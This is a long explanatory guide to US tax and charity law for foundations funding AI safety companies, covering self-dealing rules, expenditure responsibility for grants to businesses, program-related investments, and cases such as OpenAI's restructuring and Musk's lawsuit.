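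Whether the purchase is self-dealing depends mainly on who sells the shares. The donor is a disqualified person, but the company is not, because disqualified persons hold only 15% of its votes. The foundation may therefore buy new shares from the company or existing shares from an unrelated venture fund, but it may not buy shares from the donor. The donor would owe at least $200,000 in tax on a $2 million sale to the foundation, even if an independent valuer had approved the price.

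A purchase from the company could still benefit the donor. If the foundation paid $2 million for new shares worth $1.5 million, the extra $500,000 would stay in the company, and the donor's 15% stake would gain about $75,000. The IRS could treat that as a use of the foundation's assets for the donor's benefit, and as private inurement. An investment made just before the company ran out of money would raise the same suspicion, even at a fair price. The foundation should get an independent valuation, keep the donor out of the decision, and write down why it would have invested if the donor had owned nothing.

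If the donor and the donor's spouse together owned 36%, the company itself would become a disqualified person and could not sell shares to the foundation at any price. A $2 million purchase would cost the company $200,000 a year in tax, and another $4 million if nobody corrected it. A manager who knowingly approved the deal would owe the maximum tax of $20,000. A $2 million grant for the interpretability project would also be self-dealing, however much the public gained. Calling the purchase a program-related investment would not help, because that exclusion applies only to the limit on business holdings. The foundation could still buy up to 2% from one of the venture funds, as long as the purchase did not benefit the donor in some other way.

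The table shows how the foundation's options shrink as the disqualified persons' stake grows. It assumes an ordinary investment in voting shares.

| Votes held by disqualified persons | Most the foundation may own | Most it may own if outsiders control the company | Can the company sell it shares or accept a grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 20% | Yes |
| 25% | 2% | 10% | Yes |
| 36% | 2% | 2% | No |

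A public charity would have more freedom. It could buy the shares from the company, or even from the donor, if it paid no more than they were worth. A donor who owns a large part of a safety company may therefore find it easier to support the company personally, or to let an independent public charity decide whether to fund it.

### Safety donors who held shares in AI companies

The best-known case involves Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, the main donors behind Good Ventures, the private foundation whose grants Coefficient Giving recommends. According to Forbes' *Inside a Billionaire Couple's Plan*, Moskovitz invested in AI developer Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved the stake, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci,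 2025) gives the same account.

Tuna told Forbes that she and Moskovitz wanted to put any large financial return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple's money paid for research and policy work that could affect Anthropic's business, while Moskovitz owned part of the company. If the vehicle is a charity, the transfer removed the couple's private gain, which is the main concern of the insider rules. But the vehicle will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so anyone who both directs its money and advises on AI grants still has a reason to want the company to succeed.

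Neither report names the vehicle or gives its legal form. A private foundation would have to observe the limits on business holdings, but the stake would probably fall within the 2% safe harbour, because $500 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion.

Sam Bankman-Fried also funded work on AI risk while his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, owned a stake in Anthropic, in which it had invested $500 million. After FTX collapsed, the stake sold for $884 million, and the proceeds went towards repaying its customers (Fortune, 2025). A charity that expects to receive a donor's AI shares should not commit the money in advance, because creditors may have a better claim. Jaan Tallinn, another major safety donor, has also invested in Anthropic.

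### When a charity's project becomes a company

A charity may also pay for research that its own founders later want to turn into a business. Ought, a nonprofit research lab with funding from Open Philanthropy, built Elicit, an AI assistant for finding and summarising scientific papers. In 2023 Elicit left Ought to become a public benefit corporation and raised $9 million from investors. Such a move can help the work grow, but the new shareholders could profit from early development that donors paid for.

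The law requires a company controlled by a nonprofit's insiders to pay fair market value for what it takes from the nonprofit. Suppose a nonprofit lab owns testing software worth $3 million. Its two directors start a company in which they hold 70% of the votes, and the company buys the software for $1 million. The $2 million difference is an excess benefit. The company would owe $500,000 in tax. It would also have to repay the $2 million with interest or face a further tax of $4 million. If the lab were a private foundation, it could not sell the software to the directors' company even for the full $3 million.

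Fair value is hard to establish for early research that has earned nothing. A valuer can estimate what the software would cost to rebuild, what income it might bring, or what buyers have paid for something similar, and the three estimates may be very different. The lab could take shares or a royalty instead of cash, which would give it part of any later success but nothing if the company failed. Much of a lab's value may also lie in its researchers, who are free to resign and join the new company. The lab can't charge for them as it can for its code, data, name and contracts.

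When Apollo Research became a company, it followed the standard procedure and paid its nonprofit an independently assessed price for the intellectual property. Its announcement does not include the price or the valuer's name. Apollo had publicly raised the possibility of a change in 2023, and reports that it was open with its funders about it. It reserved two existing or future board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. The nonprofit's remaining money is to go to related work, such as building the field of AI evaluations.

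Luthien, a smaller safety group, announced a similar change in 2026. It had joined a start-up programme that accepted only for-profit companies, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax status. It settled the use of its existing grants with each funder separately. The founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company, so Luthien did not need to transfer it. A funder in a similar case would want to check who owned the work staff did while the nonprofit was paying them, since such work normally belongs to the employer.

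State attorneys general can challenge a sale that shortchanges a charity. In California, a charity must notify the attorney general at least 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. A lab that sells one project and keeps others may not have to give notice, so the attorney general may never hear of the sale. A funder can protect itself by requiring the lab to report any planned conversion, get an independent valuation, and return or reassign unspent money.

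### OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring involved far larger sums. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Good Ventures gave it $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on its board from 2017 to 2021. The grant went to a charity and bought no shares. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, and Forbes reports that neither Good Ventures nor the couple who founded it owns any of the subsidiary.

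OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary capped what its investors could earn, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. Fast Company (2025) quotes OpenAI's board attributing the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and notes that the new plan still removed the cap on investors' returns.

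OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The two attorneys general allowed this only after OpenAI made several concessions, including keeping the nonprofit in control, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) reported that the nonprofit's initial stake was worth roughly $130 billion. Octagon AI, a market research service, puts the stake at 26%.

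Whether $130 billion was a fair price depends on how much money OpenAI makes. If its profits never exceed the old caps, the nonprofit gave up a claim that would have paid nothing and received a very valuable stake. If profits go far above the caps, most of the excess will go to other shareholders, whereas under the old terms most of it would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI promised the nonprofit more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up for part of that loss.

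The OpenAI Foundation can hold 26% of the company only because, despite its name, it is not a private foundation for tax purposes. A private foundation with that stake would exceed the 20% limit, and it could not use the exception for companies controlled by outsiders if it controlled the company itself.

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by turning a charity into a business and profiting from it. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the for-profit structure, and make OpenAI and its investor Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm, and that he had no charitable trust to enforce because his donations came without conditions, according to Michigan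 Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The court dismissed Musk's case without deciding who was right about the trust. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim, and the jury found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, according to Swift and Miller's (2026) *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The judge accepted the jury's finding. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington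 Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

A donor who wants to be able to enforce a charitable purpose should therefore write it into the grant agreement, along with a right to sue, and act soon after the first sign of a breach. California law gives the attorney general longer, ten years, to bring a case over charitable assets, and the attorney general does not need to have donated to the charity.

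## Making a grant to a company

A private foundation may give money to recipients other than charities. PKF O'Connor Davies' *Key Tax and Compliance Considerations for Private Foundation Year End Readiness* (2026), an accounting firm's checklist, includes taxable corporations among the grant recipients for which a foundation must exercise expenditure responsibility. The example company could therefore receive its $2 million as a grant.

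### When a foundation may fund a business

The IRS's *Expenditures for noncharitable purposes*, a Treasury regulation, contains the basic rule. A foundation may fund an organisation that is not a 501(c)(3) charity if the payment is a charitable act in itself or a program-related investment. Otherwise, the foundation must be reasonably sure that the recipient will use the money only for charitable purposes. The recipient must keep the money in a separate fund for those purposes until all of it is spent, and the foundation must exercise expenditure responsibility.

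An emergency payment that helps a destitute shopkeeper reopen after a flood could be a charitable act in itself, because it relieves hardship. But a research grant to the example company doesn't benefit the public until its researchers find something and publish it, so the foundation would need the separate fund.

The grant must also pay for a particular piece of work. *Expenditure Responsibility*, an outline by the law firm Adler & Colvin, explains that a recipient with non-charitable activities can receive money for specific charitable projects but not for general support. The example company sells software, so the foundation could pay for the interpretability project but could not add $2 million to the company's general budget.

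The foundation also cannot avoid these rules by giving the $2 million to a public charity with instructions to pass it on to the company. Under the Treasury's procedural rules, reproduced in Missouri Southern State University's *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations*, that would count as a grant from the foundation to the company. It would not count as one if the charity chose the company completely independently of the foundation, even if the foundation had reason to expect that choice.

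### The procedure

Expenditure responsibility requires the foundation to make "all reasonable efforts" and set up adequate procedures, but not to guarantee the outcome. The foundation would owe no tax if the researchers did the agreed work but found no warning signs of deception in any model.

Before making the grant, the foundation must find out enough to give a reasonable person assurance that the company will use the money properly. It looks at the company's history, its managers and any readily available information about its practices. A larger or longer grant calls for more checking.

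The regulation's examples show that a new organisation can pass a foundation's inquiry. In one, a newly formed group wants to open neighbourhood clinics to combat drug abuse. Its officials have never managed a grant, and one has a narcotics conviction. The foundation makes a sufficient inquiry by checking references and police records and interviewing the convicted official's probation officer. It concludes that the officials are well qualified because local drug users are likely to trust them.

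For the example company, the foundation could speak to earlier funders and read the researchers' published work. It should also look at the company's accounts. The company spends $1.5 million a year more than its customers pay, so with $1 million in the bank it would run out of money in about eight months if its investors stopped funding it. The foundation should ask for a list of shareholders to check whether any of the foundation's own insiders are on it.

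**A written agreement.** An officer or director of the company must sign it. The agreement must state the purpose of the grant, and the company must promise to:

- repay any money it does not use for that purpose;
- report every year on its spending and progress;
- keep records and let the foundation see its books at reasonable times;
- spend none of the money on lobbying, influencing elections, non-charitable activities, or grants that break the foundation rules.

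Under the ban on lobbying, the researchers may still publish nonpartisan research that bears on a bill, and they may give a congressional committee technical advice if it asks in writing. They may not use the grant to urge legislators to pass an AI safety law. The terms for a program-related investment are slightly different.

Adler & Colvin read the separate-fund requirement as allowing either a separate bank account or separate bookkeeping. A separate bank account is safer for a start-up because it makes it easier to see whether the company has used grant money to pay its other bills.

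**The company must report to the foundation each year.** Each report covers the company's accounting year and must describe its spending, its progress and whether it has kept to the grant's terms. If the project ran from July 2027 to June 2029 and the company's accounting year ended in December, the company would owe reports for 2027 and 2028 and a final report for 2029. The foundation does not have to verify a report unless it has reason to doubt it.

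**Reports to the IRS.** The foundation reports the grant on Form 990-PF, its annual return, every year until the company's reporting duty ends. It must give:

- the company's name and address;
- the date and amount of the grant;
- its purpose;
- how much the company has spent;
- any misuse the foundation knows of;
- the dates of the company's reports;
- the date and result of any check on those reports.

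For the 2025 form, the IRS asks for a separate report on each such grant. A foundation may attach the company's own report instead of writing a new one. The form is open to public inspection, so the company should keep trade secrets out of its report.

**Action after misuse.** If the foundation learns that the company may have misused the money, it must stop paying and try to get the money back or have the company restore it to the project. After a first misuse, the foundation may resume payments once the company has promised not to misuse money again and has taken extraordinary precautions to prevent it. After a second misuse, the company must also have returned or restored the money. The foundation doesn't have to sue if the company probably couldn't pay.

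The foundation also needs to document each step. In *Mannheimer Charitable Trust v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court held that a foundation's grants to two other foundations were taxable. According to the IRS's guide for examiners, *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation's documents lacked the required promises. Adler & Colvin report that the foundation had supervised the grants adequately but had not properly documented its supervision. They also advise keeping notes of the initial inquiry, because a foundation would have to prove in an audit that it made one.

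### What a public charity must do

A public charity making the same grant does not have to follow this procedure, unless the money comes from a donor-advised fund. It still has to satisfy a 1968 IRS ruling, *Rev. Rul. 68-489*, which allows a charity to fund non-charities if it keeps control and discretion over how they use the money and has records showing that they used it for charitable purposes.

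A public charity also has more leeway. It would owe no automatic tax if the company sent a report late, and it could choose how to check the spending. But it would still risk its exemption if it gave the company $2 million and never checked how the money was spent.

### When a contract fits better

A foundation sometimes needs work done for its own use. Before deciding which projects to fund, for instance, it might pay the example company $80,000 to compare existing interpretability methods. That would be a purchase of services, so the foundation would not need to exercise expenditure responsibility.

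The definition of "grants" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) excludes payments for personal services that help a foundation plan, evaluate or develop its programmes, even if the payee is a company. In a 1974 ruling, the IRS applied this definition to a foundation that hired consultants to design model curricula and training materials for its own programme for teachers, and treated their fees as payment for services rather than grants.

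Ownership of the results also helps distinguish a grant from a contract. Tax Stringer, an accountants' newsletter, explains in discussing a related tax rule that the arrangement suggests a contract if the foundation keeps the intellectual property and a grant if the recipient does.

The interpretability project looks like a grant under these tests because the company designed it, would keep some rights, and would publish the results. Calling it a contract would not change that, and the foundation could owe tax on the whole $2 million if the IRS disagreed with the label. A foundation that is unsure can follow the grant procedure anyway.

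A contract can suit a company better because a fair price may include a normal profit, whereas a research grant usually covers only costs. However, the foundation must be able to justify the price. Unreasonable fees are taxable expenditures unless the foundation can show that it acted with ordinary business care and believed in good faith that the fees were reasonable.

### Writing the $2 million agreement

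The purpose clause matters most, because it determines what counts as misuse. "To advance AI safety" is too broad, since the company could say the same of its commercial software. A better clause would be "to identify internal signals that precede deceptive answers in openly available language models, test whether they appear in other models, and publish the results".

The foundation could then attach this budget:

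| Budget line | Amount | What the company may charge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three researchers | $1,300,000 | Pay and benefits for time spent on the project | Payroll and monthly timesheets |
| Computing | $550,000 | Rented computing at the price the company pays | Invoices and usage logs |
| Outside review | $50,000 | Fees for independent researchers who check the results | Contracts and invoices |
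| Administration | $100,000 | Accounting and a fair share of rent | Invoices and a written calculation |

**Overheads.** The rules for these grants set no percentage for overheads. In this grant, administration is 5% of the total, and the company has to show how it spent that money. A flat 20% would be simpler, but anything left after the real costs would go into the company's general funds, and the foundation would then have trouble showing that all its money went to research.

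**Shared staff.** The budget allows about $217,000 a year for each researcher. If one of them spent a fifth of the first year on the monitoring product, the company should charge the grant about $43,000 less. Monthly timesheets are more reliable than a year-end estimate made from memory. The founders should charge the grant for their time only if they do research on the project.

If the company rents a computing cluster for $100,000 a month and the funded project uses 30% of the hours, the grant should pay $30,000 a month. If a cloud provider gives the company a discount, the project should get its share. If the company wants to buy machines instead, the grant agreement should state who owns them when the project ends.

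**Publication.** The agreement should include the 60-day publication deadline and the independent review of withheld results suggested earlier. It should also name the open licence and require the company to put the code and data in a public repository with each paper, so that they remain available if the company closes. A short deadline limits the company's head start more reliably than a rule against researchers talking to product engineers before publication, which would be hard to enforce in a small company.

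The foundation could pay $500,000 every six months, making each later payment only if progress is satisfactory and reports are up to date. It would then have less to recover if something went wrong. Paying in instalments also helps if the company goes bankrupt, because holding unspent grant money in a separate account may not protect it from other creditors.

If computing prices fell and the project finished with $120,000 left, the company would have to return the money unless the foundation agreed to let it fund more work for the same purpose, such as repeating the tests on newer models. The $2 million grant would count towards the foundation's minimum annual payout, as long as the foundation and its insiders did not control the company. Any money the company returned would increase the amount the foundation had to pay out.

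The company may hire a university researcher to check its results, but it should not make a grant to the researcher's laboratory without the foundation's approval, because the foundation rules would apply to that grant too. The grant agreement should let the foundation stop paying if another company buys the grantee, but still require the grantee to publish the results it already has.

### If the money drifts into product work

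Suppose the foundation has paid $1.5 million. A month before the last $500,000 is due, it learns that two of the researchers have spent much of the past year building a detector for the company's commercial software. They have charged $300,000 of salaries and computing to the grant.

This is misuse because the work does not serve the purpose in the agreement. A change to the budget alone would not be misuse, so the foundation would not owe tax just because the company had moved $80,000 from salaries to computing for the same research.

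The foundation owes no tax if it takes all reasonable steps in response, even if it never recovers the $300,000. It should ask the company to restore the money, and it should withhold the last payment until the company has promised to stop and has put strict safeguards in place, such as having an outside accountant approve every charge to the grant. The table compares this response with two worse ones.

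| What the foundation does | Taxable amount | 20% tax | Further 100% tax if not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to recover the $300,000 and holds back the last payment until safeguards are in place | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Tries to recover the $300,000 but makes the last payment without waiting | $500,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Does nothing about the misuse and makes the last payment | $800,000 | $160,000 | $800,000 |

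Managers who knowingly agreed to a taxable payment would also owe the 5% tax described earlier, and those who refused to help correct it would owe 50%, up to $20,000 in total. These rates come from the current U.S. Code. Some older guides and the Treasury regulation reproduced in Missouri Southern State University's *Reg. 53.4945-1 Taxes on Taxable Expenditures* give 10% for the foundation and 2.5% for its managers, but Congress doubled both rates in 2006.

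If the foundation cannot recover all the money, the IRS may require other measures, such as making no more grants to the company or filing quarterly reports on all the foundation's spending. The deadline for recovering the money or taking these measures is usually 90 days after the IRS mails a formal notice that the 100% tax is due, according to the IRS's *Correction period*.

### If a report does not arrive

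A foundation can owe tax if a company fails to report on a grant, even if the company has spent every dollar properly. Suppose the foundation has paid $1 million by the end of March 2028, when the company's first annual report is due, and the company doesn't send one. If the foundation does nothing, the IRS can treat the $1 million as a taxable expenditure. The foundation would then owe $200,000, and another $1 million if it did not correct the problem in time.

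When a company hasn't sent its report, the foundation can avoid the tax if it made the grant correctly, reported it to the IRS, makes a reasonable effort to get the report, and stops all payments to the company, including those under other grants, until the report arrives. Adler & Colvin recommend noting each recipient's year-end in a calendar and keeping a record of reminders.

A missing report is also easier to correct than misuse, because the foundation only has to obtain the report, not recover the grant. If the company never produces one, the foundation can still correct the problem by investigating, establishing that nobody misused the money, making all reasonable efforts to get the report, and telling the IRS that it could not get it.

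The foundation has less room for mistakes in its own report to the IRS. In 1977, the IRS ruled that a grant was taxable because the foundation had left it off its annual return, even though the foundation added it on an amended return after the deadline.

The IRS is unlikely to excuse foundations new to funding companies for not knowing the rules. It describes a trust whose trustees had never heard of expenditure responsibility. Although they had not wilfully ignored the rules, and nobody disputed that the trust had corrected the mistake in time, the IRS refused to cancel the initial tax because ignorance of the law is not reasonable cause. The trust also could not treat its advisers' silence as advice that it didn't need to do anything.

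A manager who gives a lawyer all the facts and relies on a reasoned written opinion will ordinarily avoid personal tax, even if the opinion is wrong. In *Thorne v. Commissioner* (1992), a foundation manager who had made grants to friends, relatives and organisations that were not tax-exempt argued that he had relied on his tax adviser. The Tax Court rejected this defence, partly because most of the advice was oral.

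### How the grant affects the company's taxes

A company normally has to count a grant as income. The tax exclusions for gifts and for contributions to a company's capital rarely apply, because the company must do agreed work in return and spends the money on running costs. Federal corporate tax is 21% of profits, and many states add their own tax.

Deductions often cancel out the income from a grant. For tax years beginning after 2024, companies can again deduct the cost of research done in the United States, including software development, in the year they incur it. A company that received a $1 million grant and spent it all on US research in the same year would normally have no extra taxable profit.

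The example company would probably owe no federal income tax on the grant even if it received the full $2 million at the start. Its income that year would be $5.5 million, including $3.5 million from customers. It would spend $6 million, with $5 million going to its usual expenses and $1 million to the project. If all that spending were deductible, it would have a loss of $500,000.

The timing of a grant matters more for a profitable company. If the company received $2 million in the first year but spent only $1 million, it could owe $210,000 in federal tax on the rest. Deducting the second year's research could save it the same amount if it was still profitable. The foundation can reduce the early tax bill by paying in instalments as the work proceeds.

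Research abroad can create a larger tax bill. A US company must deduct the cost of foreign research over 15 years, starting from the middle of the first year. If it spent a $1 million grant entirely on researchers in London, it could deduct only about $33,000 in the first year. A profitable company would then owe about $203,000 in federal tax on the grant, with none of the money left to pay it. The company and the foundation should agree on who will pay this tax before they sign.

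The federal research tax credit will rarely help, because a company generally cannot claim it for research that someone else has funded.

### Whether the procedure is worth the cost

The Council on Foundations' *What is Expenditure Responsibility?* reports that foundations often find the procedure less burdensome than it first appears. Adler & Colvin note that many foundations already do most of it when they fund public charities. For these foundations, the extra work is mainly adapting the agreement, checking the separate fund and completing the IRS report.

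The cost of legal advice and staff time depends more on the number of grants than on their size. Suppose a foundation's first grant to a company takes $10,000 of legal advice and 60 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The total of $16,000 would be 0.8% of a $2 million grant but 32% of a $50,000 grant. The company would also spend staff time on timesheets and reports.

On those figures, the procedure is clearly worthwhile for the example project, where a serious mistake could cost the foundation $400,000 in initial tax alone. For a $50,000 project, the foundation might do better to support a public charity that chooses its own recipients, although the charity might not choose this company.

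Later grants should take less work. The foundation can reuse its first agreement or start from the editable sample listed in the Council on Foundations' *Expenditure Responsibility*. It usually will not need to repeat the inquiry for a company that has used all its earlier grants properly and filed its reports. A small first grant can therefore make sense if the foundation expects to fund the company again.

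## Investing in a company from a foundation's charitable budget

A grant gives a foundation no share in a company's success. If the example company took a $2 million grant and later sold for $150 million, its owners would keep the whole price. A private foundation can instead put the $2 million into a program-related investment (PRI) and receive shares or a promise of repayment. It must still exercise expenditure responsibility and be able to show that it invested for a charitable purpose and not to make money.

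### The tax on risky investments

A foundation that loses its endowment on speculative shares has nothing left to give away, so section 4944 taxes investments that "jeopardize" a foundation's charitable purposes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reg. 53.4944-1 Initial Taxes*, the tax applies if the managers did not use ordinary business care and prudence in providing for the foundation's long-term and short-term financial needs. The IRS judges each investment as part of the whole portfolio and on the facts when it was made, so a later loss does not make a prudent investment taxable.

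The Treasury illustrates the rule with a foundation that has $100,000 and invests $8,000 in a young company. The company's new product must compete with a well-established alternative, and most advisers rate the shares as high-risk. This may be a jeopardizing investment. But the same purchase is not jeopardizing if the company's managers have successfully started businesses before and the company already has substantial orders. The example company has some evidence of this kind, since customers pay it $3.5 million a year, but it loses $1.5 million a year.

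The tax is 10% of the investment for each year or part of a year the foundation holds it, according to OpenJurist's *Taxes on investments which jeopardize charitable purpose*. On $2 million, that is $200,000 a year. If the foundation does not sell in time, it owes another 25%, or $500,000. A manager who knowingly took part owes 10% a year, up to $10,000 per investment, and one who refuses to agree to a sale owes 5%, up to $20,000.

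PRIs are exempt from this tax, so a foundation may make an investment on which it expects to lose money, as long as the investment qualifies as a PRI.

### What makes an investment program-related

**The investment's primary purpose must be charitable.** *Reg. 53.4944-3 Exception for Program-Related Investments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the investment to significantly further the foundation's exempt activities. For the example company, the evidence would be much the same as for a grant. Adler & Colvin add that the investment must fit the foundation's own charter. A foundation that exists only to promote the arts could not make a PRI in an interpretability company.

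**The foundation would not have invested but for that purpose.** This part of the test concerns the foundation's reasons. A foundation could ask whether it would have bought the same shares at the same price if the company had made accounting software.

Many funders also ask whether the work would go ahead without them. The Gates Foundation asks this about every grant and PRI, according to a 2016 article by the law professor Paul Brest in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The regulation does not explicitly require this, but most of the Treasury's examples involve a business that could not get the money elsewhere on workable terms. The example company should therefore show the foundation any refusals it has had from investors.

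**Making money must not be a significant purpose.** The IRS considers whether people investing only for profit would likely accept the same terms. A below-market loan passes easily. A market-rate loan can also pass if the borrower is so risky or has so little security that no commercial lender would make the loan. Adler & Colvin report that the IRS has approved PRI loans with annual interest rates from 0% to 15%.

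**A foundation may not make a program-related investment (PRI) to influence legislation or an election, even as a minor aim.** This could matter to a safety company, because a law requiring businesses to monitor their AI agents would bring it customers. The Treasury lets a company that has received a PRI talk to legislators about bills of direct interest to it, but only if the cost would be a deductible business expense. Congress has since ended the deduction for most lobbying, so the company should pay for any lobbying from its own revenue and promise in writing not to use the foundation's money for it.

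### Why a high return is allowed

A program-related investment can make a large profit. The Treasury's rule concerns the foundation's purpose when it invested, so significant income or a rise in value is not, without other evidence, conclusive proof that the foundation was seeking financial gain. A risky company may offer a small chance of a very large gain and still be a poor investment on average.

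The ten examples of program-related investments (PRIs) that the Treasury published in the 1970s mostly concerned poor people and run-down neighbourhoods. In 2016 it added nine more. One new example in the Federal Register's *Examples of Program-Related Investments* (2016) involves a start-up that collects recyclable waste in a developing country. A few investors who care about the environment have bought shares, but the company cannot raise enough from others because the expected return is too low for the risk. A foundation buys shares on the same terms as those early investors. The purchase is a PRI even though the shares could earn a high return if the business succeeds.

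In a variation, the start-up offers shares to anyone who will also make it a cheap loan. Commercial investors refuse because the package pays too little for the risk. The foundation accepts the same offer, and both the loan and the shares are program-related investments.

One commenter asked the Treasury to add that a PRI may pay more than the prime rate, the interest rate banks charge their best customers. The Treasury saw no need, because its examples compare a PRI with other investments of similar risk and do not set a fixed ceiling.

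The IRS has also accepted mixed motives. Adler & Colvin describe a private ruling on a foundation's investment in a company that financed environmentally friendly businesses and aimed to give its investors a return. The foundation expected to make money but told the IRS that the return alone would not justify the risk, and the IRS approved the investment as a PRI. A private ruling protects only the foundation that asked for it, but it shows how the IRS has reasoned.

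### The drug company and the failed share purchase

In the example closest to AI safety, a drug company has shown that it could develop a vaccine within ten years for a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries. Neither the company nor its competitors will pay for the work, because the likely return is too low. A foundation persuades the company to go ahead by buying shares in a new subsidiary that will develop the vaccine.

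The subsidiary must sell the vaccine to poor people in developing countries at a price they can afford, but it may charge everyone else the market rate. It must also publish its results fully and promptly, on almost the same terms as the IRS's 1976 ruling on research for companies. The foundation expects a lower return than investors would normally demand for the risk, and its main purpose in investing is to fund scientific research in the public interest.

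A foundation could use similar terms to fund a tool for monitoring AI agents. The tool would probably not qualify for a grant if the company kept it closed.

| The vaccine investment | A similar term for a monitoring tool |
|---|---|
| Drug companies will not pay for the vaccine because the return is too low | Investors have refused to pay for a version designed for public use |
| A new subsidiary does the work | A subsidiary, or a team with its own accounts, builds that version |
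| Poor people can afford the vaccine | Universities, charities and public bodies get the tool free or at cost |
| Other buyers pay the market rate | Businesses pay the normal price |
| The subsidiary publishes its results promptly, but may protect its patents | The company publishes its detection methods, test data and error rates on the same terms |
| The foundation expects a below-market return | The foundation expects a below-market return |

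The access term is weaker evidence of a charitable purpose for a monitoring tool than for the vaccine, because the vaccine would reach poor people who might otherwise fall ill, while most organisations that need to monitor AI agents are businesses that can pay. Free copies for universities would help, but the foundation would do better to rely mainly on the published research. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that research to cure a disease can be charitable even if the disease does not mainly affect developing countries, so a scientific PRI does not have to benefit the poor.

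Another commenter wanted the Treasury to drop the publication requirement from the vaccine example, arguing that affordable vaccines were charitable enough. The Treasury kept the requirement because the example followed a real private ruling, but noted that investments lacking some of the example's features could still qualify. An investment in a safety company that could not publish some dangerous results could therefore qualify too, though the company would have to rely more on its other commitments.

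The Treasury also declined to write special examples for benefit corporations because that status would not change the result, so being a PBC does not help the example company here.

Large companies can qualify too. In an older example, a foundation makes a cheap loan to a financially secure, publicly traded company to persuade it to open a plant in a deteriorated urban area, which the company would otherwise consider too risky. A foundation might use the same reasoning to lend to a frontier laboratory for safety work that the laboratory would not otherwise do. The foundation would need strong evidence that the laboratory had decided against the work, and the concerns about private benefit would remain.

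The Council on Foundations' *Examples of Permissible and Impermissible Program-Related Investments* reprints the one example of a failed PRI, in which a foundation buys $100,000 of a company's shares and spends the dividends on its charitable work. The purchase cannot be program-related because the charitable work benefits only from the dividends, not from owning the shares. Buying shares in a leading AI developer to spend the profits on safety grants would fail to qualify for the same reason, though the foundation could still make the purchase as an ordinary investment.

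### Buying 10% of the example company

Suppose the foundation pays $2 million for 10% of the example company, and the company spends the money on the interpretability project. The foundation estimates a 10% chance that another business will buy the company for $150 million, and otherwise expects the shares to be worth nothing.

In a sale, the foundation would receive 10% of $150 million, or $15 million. Multiplying that by the 10% chance of a sale gives expected proceeds of $1.5 million, which is $500,000 less than the foundation paid. This calculation leaves out two things that would usually lower the figure further. The company would probably issue new shares to later investors, which would dilute the foundation's stake to less than 10%, and money received years from now is worth less than money today.

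| Assumptions | Foundation's share of the sale price | Expected proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% stake, 10% chance of a sale | $15 million | $1.5 million |
| Stake diluted to 7% | $10.5 million | $1.05 million |
| Stake diluted to 7%, sale in six years, discounted at 10% a year | $10.5 million | About $590,000 in today's money |
| 10% stake, 20% chance of a sale | $15 million | $3 million |

The first three rows are evidence that the foundation was not investing to make money, since an investor who shared its estimates but cared only about profit would have refused the deal. They also show how a bad bet can still return seven and a half times its cost if it succeeds.

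To establish that an investment is charitable, a foundation has to show that the research serves the public and that it invested for that reason. Calculating that the investment will lose money on average is not enough, because a lottery ticket also loses money on average and buying one is not charitable.

The result also depends heavily on guesses. The expected proceeds would equal the cost if the chance of a sale were 13.3% instead of 10%. Adding a 20% chance of a smaller, $30 million sale would bring the expected proceeds to $2.1 million before dilution and discounting. The foundation should write down where its estimates came from before it invests, because a spreadsheet prepared after an IRS inquiry will be weak evidence.

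Other investors' behaviour is better evidence of whether a deal appeals to people who want a profit than the foundation's own estimates. The foundation has a good case if several venture funds turned down the same shares at the same price. If a venture fund is buying alongside it, the IRS may ask why the foundation thinks the deal is unattractive to profit-seeking investors. The recycling example shows that investing on the same terms as others does not necessarily disqualify the investment, but those earlier investors cared about the environment and were too few to fund the business.

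A foundation that pays $2 million for shares worth $1.5 million is giving the company a $500,000 subsidy, which may benefit the existing shareholders. Brest describes foundations as struggling to find a balance, since terms that are too generous to the company may give it an impermissible private benefit, while terms that are too good for the foundation make profit look like a significant purpose. The foundation should therefore be able to show what the public receives for the $500,000, such as open-source code and results that the company would not otherwise have produced.

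### If the company fails, and if it succeeds

A PRI counts towards the minimum that a foundation must pay out each year. If the foundation has $100 million and must pay out about $5 million, buying the shares covers $2 million of that in the year of purchase. Brown (2026) adds in *Demystifying Program-Related Investing* that a foundation excludes its outstanding PRIs from the assets on which it calculates the 5% payout. Holding the shares would therefore reduce its required payout by about $100,000 a year.

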